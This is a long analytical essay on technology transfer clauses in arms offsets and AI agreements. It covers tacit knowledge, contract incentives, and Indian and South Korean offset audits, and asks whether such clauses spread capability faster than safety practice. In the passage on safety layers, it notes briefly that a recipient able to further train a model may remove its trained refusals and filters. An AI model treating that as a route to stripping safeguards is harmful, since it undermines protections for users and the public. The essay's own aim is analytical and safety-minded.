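# When technology transfer clauses spread capabilities faster than safety practices

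## Technology transfer clauses, know-how and safety practice

A technology transfer clause is a term in a sale, a licence or a market-access agreement that obliges the supplier to pass on know-how along with the goods. Governments have long written such clauses into arms purchases, and some have imposed them on foreign manufacturers that wanted to set up locally. A buyer of fighter aircraft, for example, also gets the drawings for some of the parts and a workforce trained to make them. Such clauses may now extend to artificial intelligence (AI), because some governments that negotiate for AI chips and models also ask for training and local development.

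Running a dangerous technology safely takes more than knowing how to make it work. It also takes habits of checking, staff who report their own mistakes, and someone with the authority to stop work. The hypothesis is that a clause that transfers the working knowledge without these leaves the recipient with a powerful system and weak control over it. Whether this holds depends on what clauses oblige suppliers to do, what there is to know about a technology, and what safety consists of.

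### From the buyer's demand to the supplier's credit

The most developed version of the technology transfer clause is the offset, used in the arms trade. The Bureau of Industry and Security (2011), the US Commerce Department office that collects data on offsets, defines them as compensation that a buyer requires as a condition of purchasing defence goods or services. The standard example in the bureau's *Reporting for Calendar Year 2025 on Offsets Agreements* (2026) is a company that sells a fleet of military aircraft and agrees to train plant managers in the purchasing country. *Defense offsets and political leverage* (Spindel, 2024) puts the offsets that US firms agreed to between 2000 and 2021 at $111.4 billion, with an average obligation of 64% of the purchase price.

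A deal usually starts with a published rule. India's *Defence Acquisition Procedure 2020* (Ministry of Defence, 2020) applies offsets to open foreign purchases estimated at 2,000 crore rupees (20 billion) or more, and exempts deals between governments and those with a single possible vendor. The supplier and the buyer then sign an offset agreement, which normally sets the percentage to be offset, the acceptable forms of compensation, the time allowed and any penalties. *Defense Trade* (Schinasi, 2004), testimony to Congress from its audit office, describes buyers who insist on approving each project in advance. The supplier claims credit for projects as it carries them out, and many countries let it "bank" surplus credit against future sales.

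The credit a company receives for a transfer can differ widely from its cost, because buyers apply multipliers to the things they most want. In the Bureau of Industry and Security's worked example, a company makes a $1 million sale with a 120% offset obligation, so it owes $1.2 million in offsets. The buyer offers a multiplier of six for a particular technology, and the company meets the whole obligation by transferring technology worth $200,000. Multipliers range from one to twenty, according to Spindel, with the high ones generally reserved for technology transfer. The credited value of a transfer is therefore a good guide to what the buyer wanted but a poor guide to how much anybody learned. A buyer could also apply a multiplier of six to training in accident investigation.

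Suppliers agree to technology transfer clauses mostly because they would otherwise lose the sale. Flamm (1999), in *The Policy Context for Military Aerospace Offsets*, adds that the United States deliberately transferred technology to its Cold War allies cheaply, partly to strengthen them and partly to get around barriers to their defence markets. Flamm also describes a mismatch of incentives. Suppose a contractor charges $800 million to license technology that cost taxpayers $4 billion. The contractor needs only to believe that it will lose less than the fee to the new competitor, and it does not count losses to other firms or the public.

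### Forms of clause

An offset is direct when it relates to the item sold. In Spindel's account, South Korea bought Lynx helicopters from a British-based company and in return built engines for them, which it sold back to the manufacturer. An indirect offset is unrelated to the item sold. Malaysia, for example, bought British arms and in return obtained places for its students on British PhD programmes. Either kind may transfer a lot of knowledge or very little.

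In licensed production, a manufacturer in the recipient country builds a supplier's design with the supplier's permission and documents. According to the Bureau of Industry and Security, the arrangement nearly always covers a part or component and seldom a complete weapon. The Bureau calls it co-production when two governments make the arrangement themselves, though the industry uses the two terms loosely. The trade newsletter CTO (2026) reported in September that Havoc, a US maker of unmanned systems, and the Taiwanese shipbuilder CSBC were pursuing a deal to build autonomous surface vessels in Taiwan under licence.

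A joint venture requirement lets a foreign firm operate in a country only through a company it co-owns with a local partner, as China long required of foreign carmakers. Such a rule can spread know-how without mentioning technology, because the local partner's engineers work in the shared plant every day and learn what they can.

Local-content rules set the share of a product's value that must come from domestic sources. India's "Buy (Indian)" category requires 60% of the contract price, or 50% if the design is also Indian, so the ministry in effect accepts less local content in return for ownership of the design. These rules have the weakest connection with know-how, because a supplier can often meet a cost-based percentage with seats, cables and sheet metal.

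### The ladder of capability knowledge

Capability knowledge is what a recipient must know to operate, maintain, produce, modify or design a technology. In conventional engineering, each of these tasks is generally harder to master than the one before it. In the AI column, "parameters" are the numbers that a developer sets by training a model on data, and they make up most of the model.

| Rung | Military aircraft | AI model |
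|---|---|---|
| Operate | Fly it and use its weapons | Send requests to a model on the supplier's computers |
| Maintain | Inspect, repair and overhaul it | Run a copy on local computers, watch for faults, install updates |
| Produce | Build it, or parts of it, from the supplier's drawings | Repeat a known training run with the supplier's code, data and settings |
| Modify | Fit a new radar or rewrite the mission software | Train a finished model further, so that its behaviour changes |
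| Design | Develop a successor | Devise new training methods and build a more capable model |

A factory that builds aircraft parts to a drawing usually cannot redesign the aircraft, so modifying comes after producing. With AI, a recipient that holds a model's parameters can modify a model it could never have produced, because a finished model costs almost nothing to copy and further training generally costs far less than the original run. Anyone can do this with an open-weight model, whose parameters are free to download. A clause that obliges a supplier to hand over parameters lets the recipient skip the "produce" rung without learning to train a model from scratch.

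Buyers know what level of capability they have reached and tend to ask for the next. India's 2020 rules call for transfer of critical technologies to a specified "range, depth and scope", though Janes, the defence publisher, saw less emphasis on technology transfer in that year's offset guidelines and more on industrial collaboration. JSA (2026), an Indian law firm, describes more ambitious draft rules under which India would seek source code, system architecture and ownership of designs, so that it can upgrade equipment without going back to the manufacturer. Recipients also advance without permission. Schinasi told Congress of a US subcontractor whose prime contractor made it license a subsystem to a foreign company. The licensee then developed a similar subsystem of its own and competed with the subcontractor.

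A recipient cannot develop much capability from documents alone. Much of what engineers know is tacit knowledge, which nobody has written down and which people learn by working alongside those who have it. The chemist Michael Polanyi, who introduced the idea, put it as "we can know more than we can tell." *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD* (Dennis, 2013) gives the example of the cyclotron, an early particle accelerator. Its inventors at Berkeley published many papers on it, yet other laboratories often could not build one until they hired somebody from Berkeley. When the United States opened a second nuclear weapons laboratory at Livermore in 1952, the staff had all the written knowledge of the first, but their first two tests failed. They were also trying out new designs and materials, so inexperience was probably not the whole cause. Dennis concludes that a lack of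 tacit knowledge will probably not stop a weapons programme, but the programme will fail more often early on, cost more and take longer.

Tacit knowledge can also be built into a machine. Laboratories once needed a technician with "golden hands" to copy DNA by the polymerase chain reaction, but Dennis points out that they now buy an instrument and learn to use it. A trained AI model is an extreme case, because its developers' skill went into the parameters and a recipient can benefit from it by copying a file.

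### The layers of safety practice

Safety practice means the routines, skills, reporting habits and authority to stop work by which an organisation prevents accidents and misuse. It has layers, some of which are much easier to ship or write into a contract than others.

Safety technology, meaning a device or software feature that prevents harm, is the easiest to transfer because the supplier can ship it inside the product. Examples include coded locks on weapons and, in AI, the refusals that a developer trains into a model and the filters that screen users' requests. However, a recipient that can modify the product may be able to remove these features.

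Written procedures are easy to transfer because they are already documents. A nuclear plant has a hierarchy of them, from policy directives down to instructions for a single task. The AI counterpart is a safety policy, which another company could copy in an afternoon. It lists the dangerous abilities a developer will test for and the results that would delay a release.

Trained judgement is the ability to recognise a problem that the written procedure does not cover. An AI evaluator needs it to tell whether a model lacks a dangerous ability or the test failed to bring it out. Manuals and courses help, but much of this judgement is tacit, and people acquire it on the job or in a simulator.

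Safety culture is the set of shared priorities that decides whether people follow safety practice when it takes extra time or money. The term dates from the review of the Chernobyl accident in 1986. *Safety Culture* (1991), by an expert group that advises the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), defined it as the characteristics and attitudes of organisations and individuals that ensure safety issues "receive the attention warranted by their significance". A later IAEA definition adds behaviour and institutions. The 1991 group held that good practices are not enough if staff apply them mechanically, and it proposed asking whether staff stick to the procedure when they know a quicker way, and whether they stop and think when something unforeseen happens. For an AI company, the equivalent is a team that can stop a release, and executives who back the team when a competitor is about to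 launch.

Very little of this can be written down. Caroline Pike, who advises on safety culture at the IAEA, says that culture "often affects our behaviour unconsciously", and a supplier can hardly document what its staff do without noticing. It is also hard to credit. The 1991 group expected every organisation to read its description and reply, "But this is what we do already". An offset official can confirm that a supplier delivered a training course, but not so easily that the trainees will now hold up production over a doubtful valve. Still, the group thought that culture has observable signs, including the backlog of repair orders, the hours for which safety systems are out of service, and whether staff report errors that had no consequences. A willing buyer could tie credit to measures like these.

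The outermost layer is an independent regulator. A legislature can copy the text of another country's safety law, but the IAEA's group also asks for an agency with enough staff, money and legal power, and freedom from undue interference. A private supplier cannot provide such an agency through a contract. For AI, the regulator would be a public body with experts who can test a model and the legal power to block its release.

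Safety locks and manuals are easy to transfer. The most advanced capabilities are as tacit as trained safety judgement, and clauses may fail to transfer them too. If clauses do spread capabilities faster than safety practices, something besides tacitness has to explain the difference.

### Three claims

The hypothesis runs together three claims that could be true or false separately.

The first claim is that clauses move capability knowledge. It would count against this if, some years after a deal with a clause, recipients stood no higher on the ladder than similar buyers who bought only the finished product. Credited transfers do not settle the question, as the multiplier shows, and neither does a new factory if foreign engineers still run it.

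The second claim is that technology transfer clauses spread less safety practice than capability knowledge, or spread it later. This would be doubtful if recipients' maintenance standards, error reporting and accident rates caught up with the supplier's about as fast as their production skills did. Accident counts can mislead, because an organisation with a poor safety culture may also hide its accidents, and a recipient that starts reporting honestly will look worse for a while.

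The last claim is that the clause itself causes the gap, which would otherwise be smaller. This claim matters most for policy, and it depends on what the recipient would have done without the clause. A country that would have kept buying finished products might never have reached a dangerous level of capability. But if it would have hired away engineers, stolen the plans or worked out the technology alone, it might have reached the same level with no contact with the supplier's safety staff, and the clause could have narrowed the gap. The claim fails if recipients that acquired the same capability by other routes show a gap as large or larger. Countries that demand clauses also differ from countries that do not in wealth, industry and the strength of their regulators, and any of these differences could produce a gap that appears to result from the clause.

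No existing body of evidence covers all three claims. Schinasi lists the data that US firms must report on their offsets as the purchasing country, the credited and actual value, and the type of offset; none of these concerns safety. Auditors of arms deals have mostly asked whether suppliers delivered what they owed, which bears on the first claim. Economists who study joint ventures come closest to isolating cause and effect, but they measure productivity and product quality rather than safety. Accident investigators do examine safety practice, but usually not whether the operator's know-how came through a clause. Nuclear archives record governments' decisions about sharing safety devices, and trials of safety programmes show how much deliberate effort can change practice, but neither involves an ordinary technology transfer clause. For AI, the available evidence consists of the texts of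 agreements, which contain demands and promises, and tests of finished models, which show differences in safety but not where the developers got their know-how. Nobody has run a direct test, which would follow matched recipients with and without clauses and measure both capability and safety in each for years.

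## Theory: why safety practice might lag, and why it might not

Polanyi's interest in tacit knowledge was partly political. According to Dennis, he feared that governments would take over research, and argued that they could not succeed because the knowledge that mattered was too personal for a state to possess. A government that writes a technology transfer clause is betting that he was wrong, because it expects to gain know-how within a few years by demanding it in a contract.

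### Learning without a manual

Collins (1974), in *The TEA Set*, traced how a new type of gas laser spread from the Canadian defence laboratory that invented it to seven laboratories in Britain. Much had already been published about the laser, but Collins found nobody who had built a working one from written sources alone. The laboratories that succeeded had visited or telephoned one that already had a working laser, or had exchanged staff with it. Twice, people tried to learn from somebody who "had all the particulars" but had never built the laser, and both attempts failed.

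The experts often could not say what made their own lasers work. Collins later explained in Physics Today's *Q&A* that people who worked from the circuit diagram naturally put the large, heavy capacitor on the bench, which made the lead to the top electrode too long for the laser to work. Visitors to a working laboratory copied its complicated metal frame, which held the capacitor close to the electrode. Experts also passed on unnecessary precautions. One laboratory gave the impression that the electrodes required very precise machining, which another group found impossible. An American laboratory used aluminium banister rail with complete success. A supplier that tries to teach safety practice may have the same trouble, because it may not know which of its routines prevent accidents.

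Nuclear weapons are a harder case, since governments have spent far more on copying them. *Knowing Machines* (MacKenzie, 1996) reprints a study by MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi, who interviewed nearly fifty current and former staff of weapons laboratories. The first plan for the Los Alamos laboratory, in 1942, had room for six theoretical physicists, twelve experimentalists and their assistants. Within three years the technical staff had grown to about 3,000, mostly because turning known physics into a bomb involved so many engineering problems. The Soviet Union obtained a detailed description of the American bomb from the spy Klaus Fuchs but still took four years to copy it, slightly longer than the original project. Britain took five years, even with more than twenty people who had worked at Los Alamos.

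MacKenzie and Spinardi point out limits to this evidence. Much of the time went into producing uranium and plutonium rather than into design, and the designers who stressed their own judgement may have wanted to discourage a ban on nuclear tests. Nautilus' *How Three Students Designed an Atomic Bomb* offers a partial counterexample, an American experiment in which three young physicists, chosen for their ignorance of nuclear weapons, designed one from unclassified information. But they never had to build it, and the Soviet and British teams had most of their trouble with building.

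So far the argument applies to capability at least as much as to safety, but the two differ in feedback. Collins's physicists knew when they had failed, because the laser did not work. *Learning to build the bomb* (Carrigan, 2007) describes a similar case in Iran. Engineers there had all the materials for their uranium centrifuges, but many of the machines "turned to powder". Technicians had been assembling them with bare hands, and traces of sweat were enough to unbalance a rotor that turned at least 60,000 times a minute. The engineers lost some centrifuges and probably several weeks, but they worked out for themselves that the technicians needed gloves.

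Gaps in safety practice seldom become apparent so quickly. A plant that skips inspections may run for ten years without an accident and produce more than a plant that stops for them. A recipient can therefore recover missing production know-how by trial and error, but may not learn what is missing from its safety practice until something goes badly wrong. Even experts can misjudge risks without feedback. MacKenzie and Spinardi's interviewees recalled that some American nuclear weapons designers came to trust their computer predictions too much during a voluntary halt to testing that began in 1958. A test after the halt showed that the laboratories had severely underestimated how ageing affected their weapons.

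### What a contract can count

A buyer could try to make up for this lack of feedback by paying the supplier to teach safety, but the buyer can't easily tell whether the supplier has done it. *Multitask Principal-Agent Analyses* (Holmstrom and Milgrom, 1991) models an agent who has several tasks when the principal, who hires the agent, can measure only some of them. In one of its examples, a school pays teachers according to test results, and the teachers may put more effort into the basic skills that the tests cover and less into encouraging curiosity and creative thinking.

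In their simplest model, a homeowner hires a building contractor. The contractor puts effort t₁ into finishing on time, which the homeowner can measure, and t₂ into things like attention to detail, which the homeowner cannot. The contractor's costs depend only on the total, t₁ + t₂, and the contractor is willing to do a certain amount of work for a fixed fee. The homeowner pays αx + β, where x is measured punctuality, α is the bonus rate and β is the fixed fee. Holmstrom and Milgrom also assume the job is worth nothing to the homeowner if t₂ is zero.

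If α is zero, the contractor doesn't mind how the work is divided and will follow the homeowner's wishes. If α is above zero, only time spent on punctuality earns a bonus. The contractor then moves all effort to punctuality, t₂ falls to zero, and the job is worthless. The best contract therefore has no bonus, even though the homeowner could measure punctuality.

An offset agreement is close to the opposite of that contract. The supplier earns credit only for what an official will recognise, so the agreement is nearly all bonus, with no fixed fee. The supplier may earn nothing for the months an experienced engineer spends beside a new supervisor, asking why the alarm is switched off.

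The assumption that the job is worthless without the unmeasured task is a strong one, and a buyer of aircraft parts would probably not share it. In a more general version of the model, whether the measured task deserves a bonus depends on this quantity:

B₁ − B₂ × (C₁₂ ÷ C₂₂)

B₁ is what the principal gains from a little more of the measured task, and B₂ is the same for the unmeasured task. C₁₂ is how much extra work on one task raises the cost of doing more of the other, and C₂₂ is how quickly the cost of doing more of the unmeasured task rises as the agent does more of it. When the tasks compete for the same hours, C₁₂ is positive and the best bonus for the measured task is smaller, possibly zero. If work on one makes the other easier, C₁₂ is negative, and a bonus for the measured task also increases work on the unmeasured one. Much of the disagreement about technology transfer clauses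 concerns whether C₁₂ is positive or negative for safety and production.

Holmstrom and Milgrom also found that an employer does best by giving the easily measured tasks to one worker and the hard-to-measure tasks to another. A buyer could therefore pay one organisation by results to teach production and pay another a fixed fee to coach safety. Judging by Collins's failed intermediaries, the safety coaches would need to have run such a plant themselves.

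### Who pays for an accident

A supplier that had to pay for later accidents might provide safety coaching even to a buyer who cannot measure it, but suppliers often do not have to pay. Their responsibility may end when the recipient accepts the plant, or soon after, and by then the recipient's own staff are making the daily decisions. In nuclear law, the 1963 Vienna Convention goes further by making a plant's operator liable for nuclear damage and largely shielding the suppliers.

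The recipient has more to lose than the supplier, but it doesn't bear all the harm from an accident either. An explosion at a factory harms the neighbours, and a company that goes bankrupt cannot compensate them in full. If the technology can cause harm across a border, some of the victims live under a different government from the one that signed the contract. So the supplier and the recipient can agree on a level of safety coaching that suits them both but is too low for everyone else.

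### A worked example

The numbers in this example are invented. A supplier has 100 expert-days to spend on a recipient, which needs 30 days of safety coaching. A day spent on capability earns one credit. A day of safety coaching earns one credit only if an auditor recognises it, which happens with a probability of 0.3. If the supplier spends s days on safety, its expected credit is:

(100 − s) + 0.3s = 100 − 0.7s

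The supplier expects to earn 0.7 fewer credits for each day it spends on safety instead of capability, so it spends all 100 days on capability. If it provided the 30 days of safety coaching, it would expect to earn 79 credits instead of 100.

More auditing does little to change the supplier's choice. If a safety day is recognized with probability p, it earns p credits on average, while a capability day earns 1. The supplier therefore still prefers capability at p = 0.9 and becomes indifferent only at p = 1. Liability works better. If the supplier expects to lose L credits for each of the 30 safety days it neglects, it provides the coaching when p + L is greater than 1. At p = 0.3, this means L must exceed 0.7.

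| Change to the contract | What it takes to change the result | Safety days provided |
|---|---|---|
| None | – | 0 |
| More auditing alone | Certain recognition, and even then only a tie | 0 at any lower probability |
| Minimum share for safety | Any share that the buyer enforces, such as 30% | Exactly the minimum |
| Extra credit for recognised safety days | More than 3.33 credits per day | All 100, unless the buyer sets a cap |
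| Liability alone | More than 0.7 credits per neglected day | 30 |
| Liability with a recognition probability of 0.6 | More than 0.4 credits per neglected day | 30 |

A rate of 3.33 is well within the range of multipliers that buyers already use, but without a cap it would lead the supplier to teach only safety. A minimum share is simpler, but it guarantees only days of safety teaching, and the supplier could fill them with its least useful people.

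It also matters who bears the harm. Suppose each neglected safety day raises the chance of an accident by one in a thousand, and the accident would cause 2,000 credits of damage. The expected damage is 2 credits per neglected day, twice what a capability day earns. But the supplier will provide the coaching only if it has to pay more than 35% of the damage, or 0.7 credits per neglected day. If its liability ended at handover, it would pay none of the damage and so would not provide the coaching.

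Real suppliers are less extreme than this. The hundredth day of production training is probably worth less than the first, and a supplier that has nothing useful left to teach about production may as well teach safety.

### What the recipient can take in

The recipient must be able to learn, however willing the supplier is to share. Economists call this ability absorptive capacity, and it depends on what the recipient already knows. Collins found that the number of visits a laboratory needed depended partly on the expertise it already had.

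Transfer also costs more than people tend to assume. In *Technology Transfer by Multinational Firms* (1977), the economist David Teece examined 26 international projects and found that passing on the know-how took 19% of the total project cost on average, with a range from 2% to 59%. The cost was lower when the supplier had transferred the same technology before and when the recipient was experienced. Teece did not measure the cost of safety training separately. But a supplier on a fixed budget will look for savings in an expense this large, and the cuts that carry the least risk for the supplier are those the buyer's acceptance test will not reveal.

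Absorptive capacity would make safety lag only if recipients were better prepared for production than for safety. That is plausible for a country that has machine shops and engineering graduates but few accident investigators and no independent regulator. It would not hold for a country with a long-established aviation authority that is just starting to build aircraft parts.

Weak absorptive capacity can hold back capability as much as safety practice. *Examining intangible controls* (Stewart, 2016) describes Chinese firms that bought equipment and whole companies abroad and hired foreign consultants to learn to make carbon fibre. By 2016, the only grades they could produce in more than small batches were the most common industrial ones. Sector experts told Stewart that the main barrier was bringing all the components together, which the firms had to learn gradually.

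### Why safety might keep up

A lot of safety practice is good workmanship. MacKenzie and Spinardi describe how nuclear engineers study neutronics, the behaviour of neutrons in materials such as uranium and plutonium. A weapons designer needs it to make sure the bomb explodes fully. The same knowledge stops workers from accidentally assembling a critical mass, enough material to start a chain reaction, while they machine the parts. It would be difficult to teach one use without the other.

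Iraq's bomb programme before 1991 suggests that a lack of production skill can make a weapon less safe. The design probably had to fit on a Scud missile, which limited the amount of explosive, and the designers seem to have doubted that so little explosive could compress the core evenly. They therefore planned a core so close to critical that a fire or a minor knock might have set it off. One inspector told MacKenzie and Spinardi's source that it would be unwise to stand near the bomb if it fell off a desk. Better implosion skills would have allowed a safer bomb.

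In Holmstrom and Milgrom's terms, C₁₂ is negative for skills like these. In the worked example, suppose that the first ten days of safety coaching cover inspection and calibration, and that each day saves the supplier a day of correcting faulty parts. Those days are now worth 1.3 credits each, so the supplier provides them without any audit or penalty. It still neglects the other twenty days, which cover skills such as reporting near misses and halting production, because they don't save it any work. Something similar probably holds in AI. A developer that learns to measure its models' abilities learns much of what it needs to test for dangerous ones, but that does not teach its executives to delay a release.

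People who work abroad may also bring safety habits home. Carrigan found that states which built nuclear programmes rarely recruited foreigners and instead sent their own scientists to laboratories abroad. South Africa sent Waldo Stumpf, who later ran its Atomic Energy Board, to work on a German reactor programme in Karlsruhe. Somebody who spends two years in a well-run plant sees how its staff respond to an odd instrument reading, whether or not the contract mentions it. Such habits could last, since research on post-war industrial assistance suggests that the benefits of training outlast those of machines.

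Recipients also have their own reasons to avoid accidents. Holmstrom and Milgrom point out that workers who earn strong bonuses for output tend to neglect machines they don't own, while people who own their machines look after them. After handover the recipient owns the plant, and its staff work inside it. Britain even set a stricter standard than its supplier. The Americans had assembled the Nagasaki bomb on the ground, but the British considered it unsafe for a bomber to take off with a complete weapon. They wanted to finish assembly in flight, then worried that this might accidentally start a chain reaction, and in 1950 changed the design of the bomb's core. They were reluctant to do so because they knew the old design would work. However, recipients can only guard against hazards they recognise, and Britain had its own Los Alamos veterans, who could see this one.

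The supplier's reputation can partly substitute for liability. If a licensed copy of a helicopter crashes, the original manufacturer's other customers will want to know why. In the worked example, the supplier would provide the coaching if it expected each neglected day to lose it more than 0.7 credits in future sales. Reputation works best as an incentive when accidents are public and outsiders can trace them to poor training, and hardly works when a government can keep them secret.

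Suppliers may also hold back capability more than safety. One of the laser scientists told Collins, "I've always told the truth, nothing but the truth, but not the whole truth." Others answered visitors' questions but volunteered nothing, and visitors often did not know what to ask. Commercial firms have even stronger reasons to be guarded. The contractors that Flamm described were weighing their fees against the cost of a new competitor. A supplier could lose its sales to a recipient that learns to design the next model, but it risks few sales by teaching that recipient to investigate near misses. A cautious supplier might therefore teach safety freely and share as little production know-how as the contract allows. However, the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that the more complex safety technologies are hard to share without revealing sensitive knowledge about the weapons they protect.

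## Audits and case studies of arms offsets

Arms buyers have demanded know-how for decades, but research suggests that suppliers hold most of it back. *Arms Trade Offsets and Development* (Brauer and Dunne, 2005) reviewed economists' research on Saudi Arabia, South Africa and other buyers. It found "virtually no case" in which offsets had clearly benefited a country's economy overall. Offset deals generally cost more than buying the same weapons off the shelf, and they created few new or lasting jobs. With very few exceptions, they did not lead to significant technology transfers, even within the military sector. *Arms Trade Offsets* (Brauer and Dunne, 2009) reached the same conclusion, and noted that offsets were flourishing even though the United States and the European Union by then officially opposed them.

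These conclusions are about development policy, and a recipient may be able to do something dangerous with much less technology than an economist would call "significant". A country could learn to refurbish missile motors without any visible effect on its economy. The exceptions also matter more for safety than for economics, because a single recipient with a powerful weapon and poor control over it can do a lot of harm. Still, the reviews are evidence against the idea that a transfer clause reliably spreads capability. Their conclusions cover cost, jobs, development and technology, but not safety, airworthiness or maintenance.

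### The Indian audit

In September 2020 India's state auditor, the Comptroller and Auditor General, gave Parliament a performance audit of the country's defence offsets since 2005. By March 2018 foreign suppliers had signed 46 offset contracts worth ₹66,427 crore (about 664 billion rupees). ThePrint's *CAG report flags vendors’ ‘dilly-dallying’ on offsets deals, cites Rafale as example* gives the auditor's delivery figures. Suppliers should have delivered offsets worth ₹19,223 crore by December 2018, but they had submitted claims for only ₹11,396 crore, or 59%. The defence ministry had accepted 48% of those claims by value, which was about 28% of what was due.

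Slow verification by officials explains part of the gap between claimed and verified offsets. According to NewsClick's *CAG Report on Defence Offsets Policy Reveals Failures on All Fronts*, which cites the audit by paragraph, Boeing had claimed 90% of its offsets for the P-8I patrol aircraft, while the ministry had verified only 6%. But the ministry also rejected many claims because they broke the contract or the procurement rules.

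The type of offset is a better guide to how much know-how is transferred than the amount is. Suppliers had planned to meet 90% of their obligations by value through direct purchases of Indian goods and services, and only 3.5% through direct investment in Indian companies. By 2018 they had claimed nothing for investment. The auditor "did not find a single case" of a foreign supplier transferring high technology to Indian industry, according to the news site Onmanorama. NewsClick mentions one more modest transfer, in which Russia's arms exporter supplied India's state ordnance factories with equipment for making artillery guns.

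A foreign manufacturer that buys parts for its own aircraft will send back any that crack or don't fit, so the Indian company making them has to learn inspection as well as machining. Such purchases could spread safety practice better than handing over drawings would. However, foreign suppliers can often meet an offset obligation by buying goods unrelated to aircraft. Spindel recalls a US congressman's 1986 remark that offsets might turn one defence contractor into a leading seller of shoes.

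The Indian rules made buying in India a more natural choice for suppliers than transferring technology. *Management of Defence Offsets* (2012), an earlier audit by the Comptroller and Auditor General of India, describes an offset as partial compensation for the money that leaves a country when it buys abroad. A large order for Indian components provides that compensation as well as technology does. A supplier that needs components anyway loses very little by ordering them in India, but transferring technology may create a competitor.

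India tried to change this calculation with multipliers. From 2013 it offered triple credit for advanced technology passed to the Defence Research and Development Organisation (DRDO), the government's weapons research body. PRS Legislative Research's *Standing Committee Report Summary* summarizes a July 2026 report by Parliament's Public Accounts Committee, which found that multipliers had not yet produced significant results. The committee recommended a multiplier of two for key technologies and none for anything else. It also wanted suppliers to meet at least half of their obligations through investment or technology transfer. This minimum would be harder to avoid than a multiplier, though a supplier could still choose to transfer its least valuable technology.

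Suppliers also risked little by falling short. India could fine them 5% of an unfulfilled obligation, but it seldom collected. *In 6 years, just 0.45% fine recovered from foreign vendors* (Baruah, 2020) reports that the ministry had levied ₹660 crore in penalties and recovered ₹3 crore by May 2019. In the earlier example, a supplier provided safety coaching only if it expected to lose more than 0.7 credits for each day of coaching it skipped. A 5% fine equals 0.05 credits for each credit of obligation, and at India's rate of recovery the expected loss is about 0.0002 credits. That is too little to secure production training, let alone months of coaching in how to report a near miss.

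### The Rafale and the Kaveri engine

The audit's best-known example is India's September 2016 agreement to buy 36 Rafale fighters from France for ₹59,000 crore, with offsets worth half the price. A year earlier, Dassault Aviation, which builds the Rafale, and the missile maker MBDA had proposed to meet 30% of their offset obligation by offering high technology to DRDO. DRDO wanted help with the Kaveri, a jet engine it was developing for India's light combat aircraft. The suppliers had not confirmed the transfer when the auditor reported. According to NewsClick, DRDO had proposed six projects, and Dassault and MBDA ruled out five as outside their core competence.

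This may have been more than an excuse, because neither company makes jet engines. The Rafale's engines come from another French company, Safran, so this part of the obligation fell on firms that lacked the know-how. The audit also came early, since the Rafale offsets were to begin three years after the signing and run until 2023, with most of them in the last two years.

In 2020 Safran said it remained committed to the transfer, and it restarted talks with DRDO that had run into trouble over price, according to ThePrint. India lost most of its leverage in December 2022, when it received the last of the 36 fighters. The auditor had warned that an obligation left unfulfilled after the main contract ends is "a direct benefit to the vendor". The light combat aircraft still flies on an American engine. In August 2025 the defence minister, Rajnath Singh, said India would develop a new fighter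 engine with Safran in a separate programme. If that works, India will have paid for engine know-how through joint development, after failing to get it as a condition of buying aircraft.

An engine transfer would probably have brought some safety practices too. Much of engine development consists of running engines until something breaks and working out why, and DRDO would have needed those skills to get the Kaveri into service. The failure to transfer the capability may therefore also have kept DRDO from learning those practices.

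### Producing parts before overhauling aircraft

Indian companies did gain manufacturing skills. South Asian Herald's *India Plans Technology-Driven Defense Offset Overhaul* sets out newer defence ministry figures from the Public Accounts Committee's 2026 report. By then, India had signed 56 offset contracts with obligations of $13.2 billion, and more than 350 Indian companies had registered as offset partners. The ministry credits offsets with helping to establish skills in titanium forging, advanced composites, precision machining, complex airframe structures, electronics and electro-optics. These skills belong on the "produce" rung, or at least the part of it that covers components.

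The ministry is judging its own policy here, and other policies also supported domestic manufacturers. Indian defence production more than tripled between 2014–15 and 2024–25, when the government favoured these manufacturers in its own purchases. Some of the forging and machining skills would probably have developed without offsets. The auditor had also found that three Indian companies held 59% of the projects in a sample of 28 contracts.

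India made less progress in acquiring design knowledge. The committee found that technology acquisition was still the weakest part of the programme. Foreign suppliers had offered DRDO several technologies that it judged unsuitable or that India already had. In 2026, officials were examining seven more proposals.

The "maintain" rung is where safety practice matters most from day to day. The committee noted that India is not self-reliant in the maintenance, repair and overhaul of military aircraft and helicopters, even though NewsClick reports that suppliers had been able to earn offset credit for such work since 2011. Indian companies learned to forge titanium parts while the country still depended on others to overhaul some of its aircraft, so capabilities did not develop in the order of the ladder.

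This does not prove that safety lagged. A country that sends its helicopters abroad for overhaul may get excellent work from an experienced workshop, and may be safer than one that insists on doing the job at home too soon. Self-reliance measures only who does the maintenance. To judge its quality, the committee would have needed figures such as the number of repeat faults after an overhaul, or how often inspectors found work that mechanics had signed off but not finished.

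Even whether suppliers delivered is in dispute. In December 2025 the committee estimated that about 45% of obligations were unfulfilled, and blamed this mainly on projects planned at signing that never materialised. Amit Cowshish, a former financial adviser in the ministry, objects in The Wire's *PAC's Retrospective Examination of Defence Offsets Seems Odd* that suppliers had submitted claims for 93% of what was due by January 2026, and that the ministry had audited 78% of those claims. He sees the problem as administrative delay rather than widespread default.

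Both figures could be right. Claims came to $9.45 billion, or 72% of everything suppliers had promised, including offsets due as late as 2033. If officials have settled 78% of those claims, they have settled 56% of the total, which leaves 44%. The committee's 45% may therefore include a lot of work that suppliers have finished but officials have not checked, as well as some that is not yet due.

Cowshish also thinks that offsets were never likely to secure cutting-edge technology, because manufacturers will not share their most sensitive knowledge just to satisfy an offset. The government may have come to agree. The Tribune reported that within a week of the 2020 audit, the government announced the exemption for deals between governments, a category that includes the Rafale purchase. Cowshish writes that India has signed no new offset contract for five years and that its draft procurement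 rules of February 2026 contain no offset guidelines. The ministry told the committee about a different draft, which would keep offsets but limit them largely to advanced technology and investment in aircraft maintenance. Whether or not it keeps offsets, India still aims to acquire know-how, as the draft rules that JSA described show.

### South Korea, Brazil, Malaysia and Indonesia

South Korea has done much better out of offsets than India. It already had experience in aircraft manufacturing, including the Lynx helicopter engines that Spindel cites. When it chose the American F-35 fighter in 2014, it asked Lockheed Martin for technology to help design its own fighter, now called the KF-21. The US government was willing to release most of what South Korea wanted, but in 2015 it refused four items, related to an electronically scanned radar, an infrared search-and-track sensor, an electro-optical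 targeting system and a radio-frequency jammer. South Korea then developed its own versions with some foreign help, and the KF-21 first flew in 2022, with American engines.

The refusals came from a government, not the supplier. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Offsets in Defense Trade* warns exporters that anything they offer as an offset may need an export licence, and advises them to consult the authorities before making some kinds of offer. A technology transfer clause can therefore promise items that the supplier has no right to deliver, and the most advanced items are the most likely to be refused a licence.

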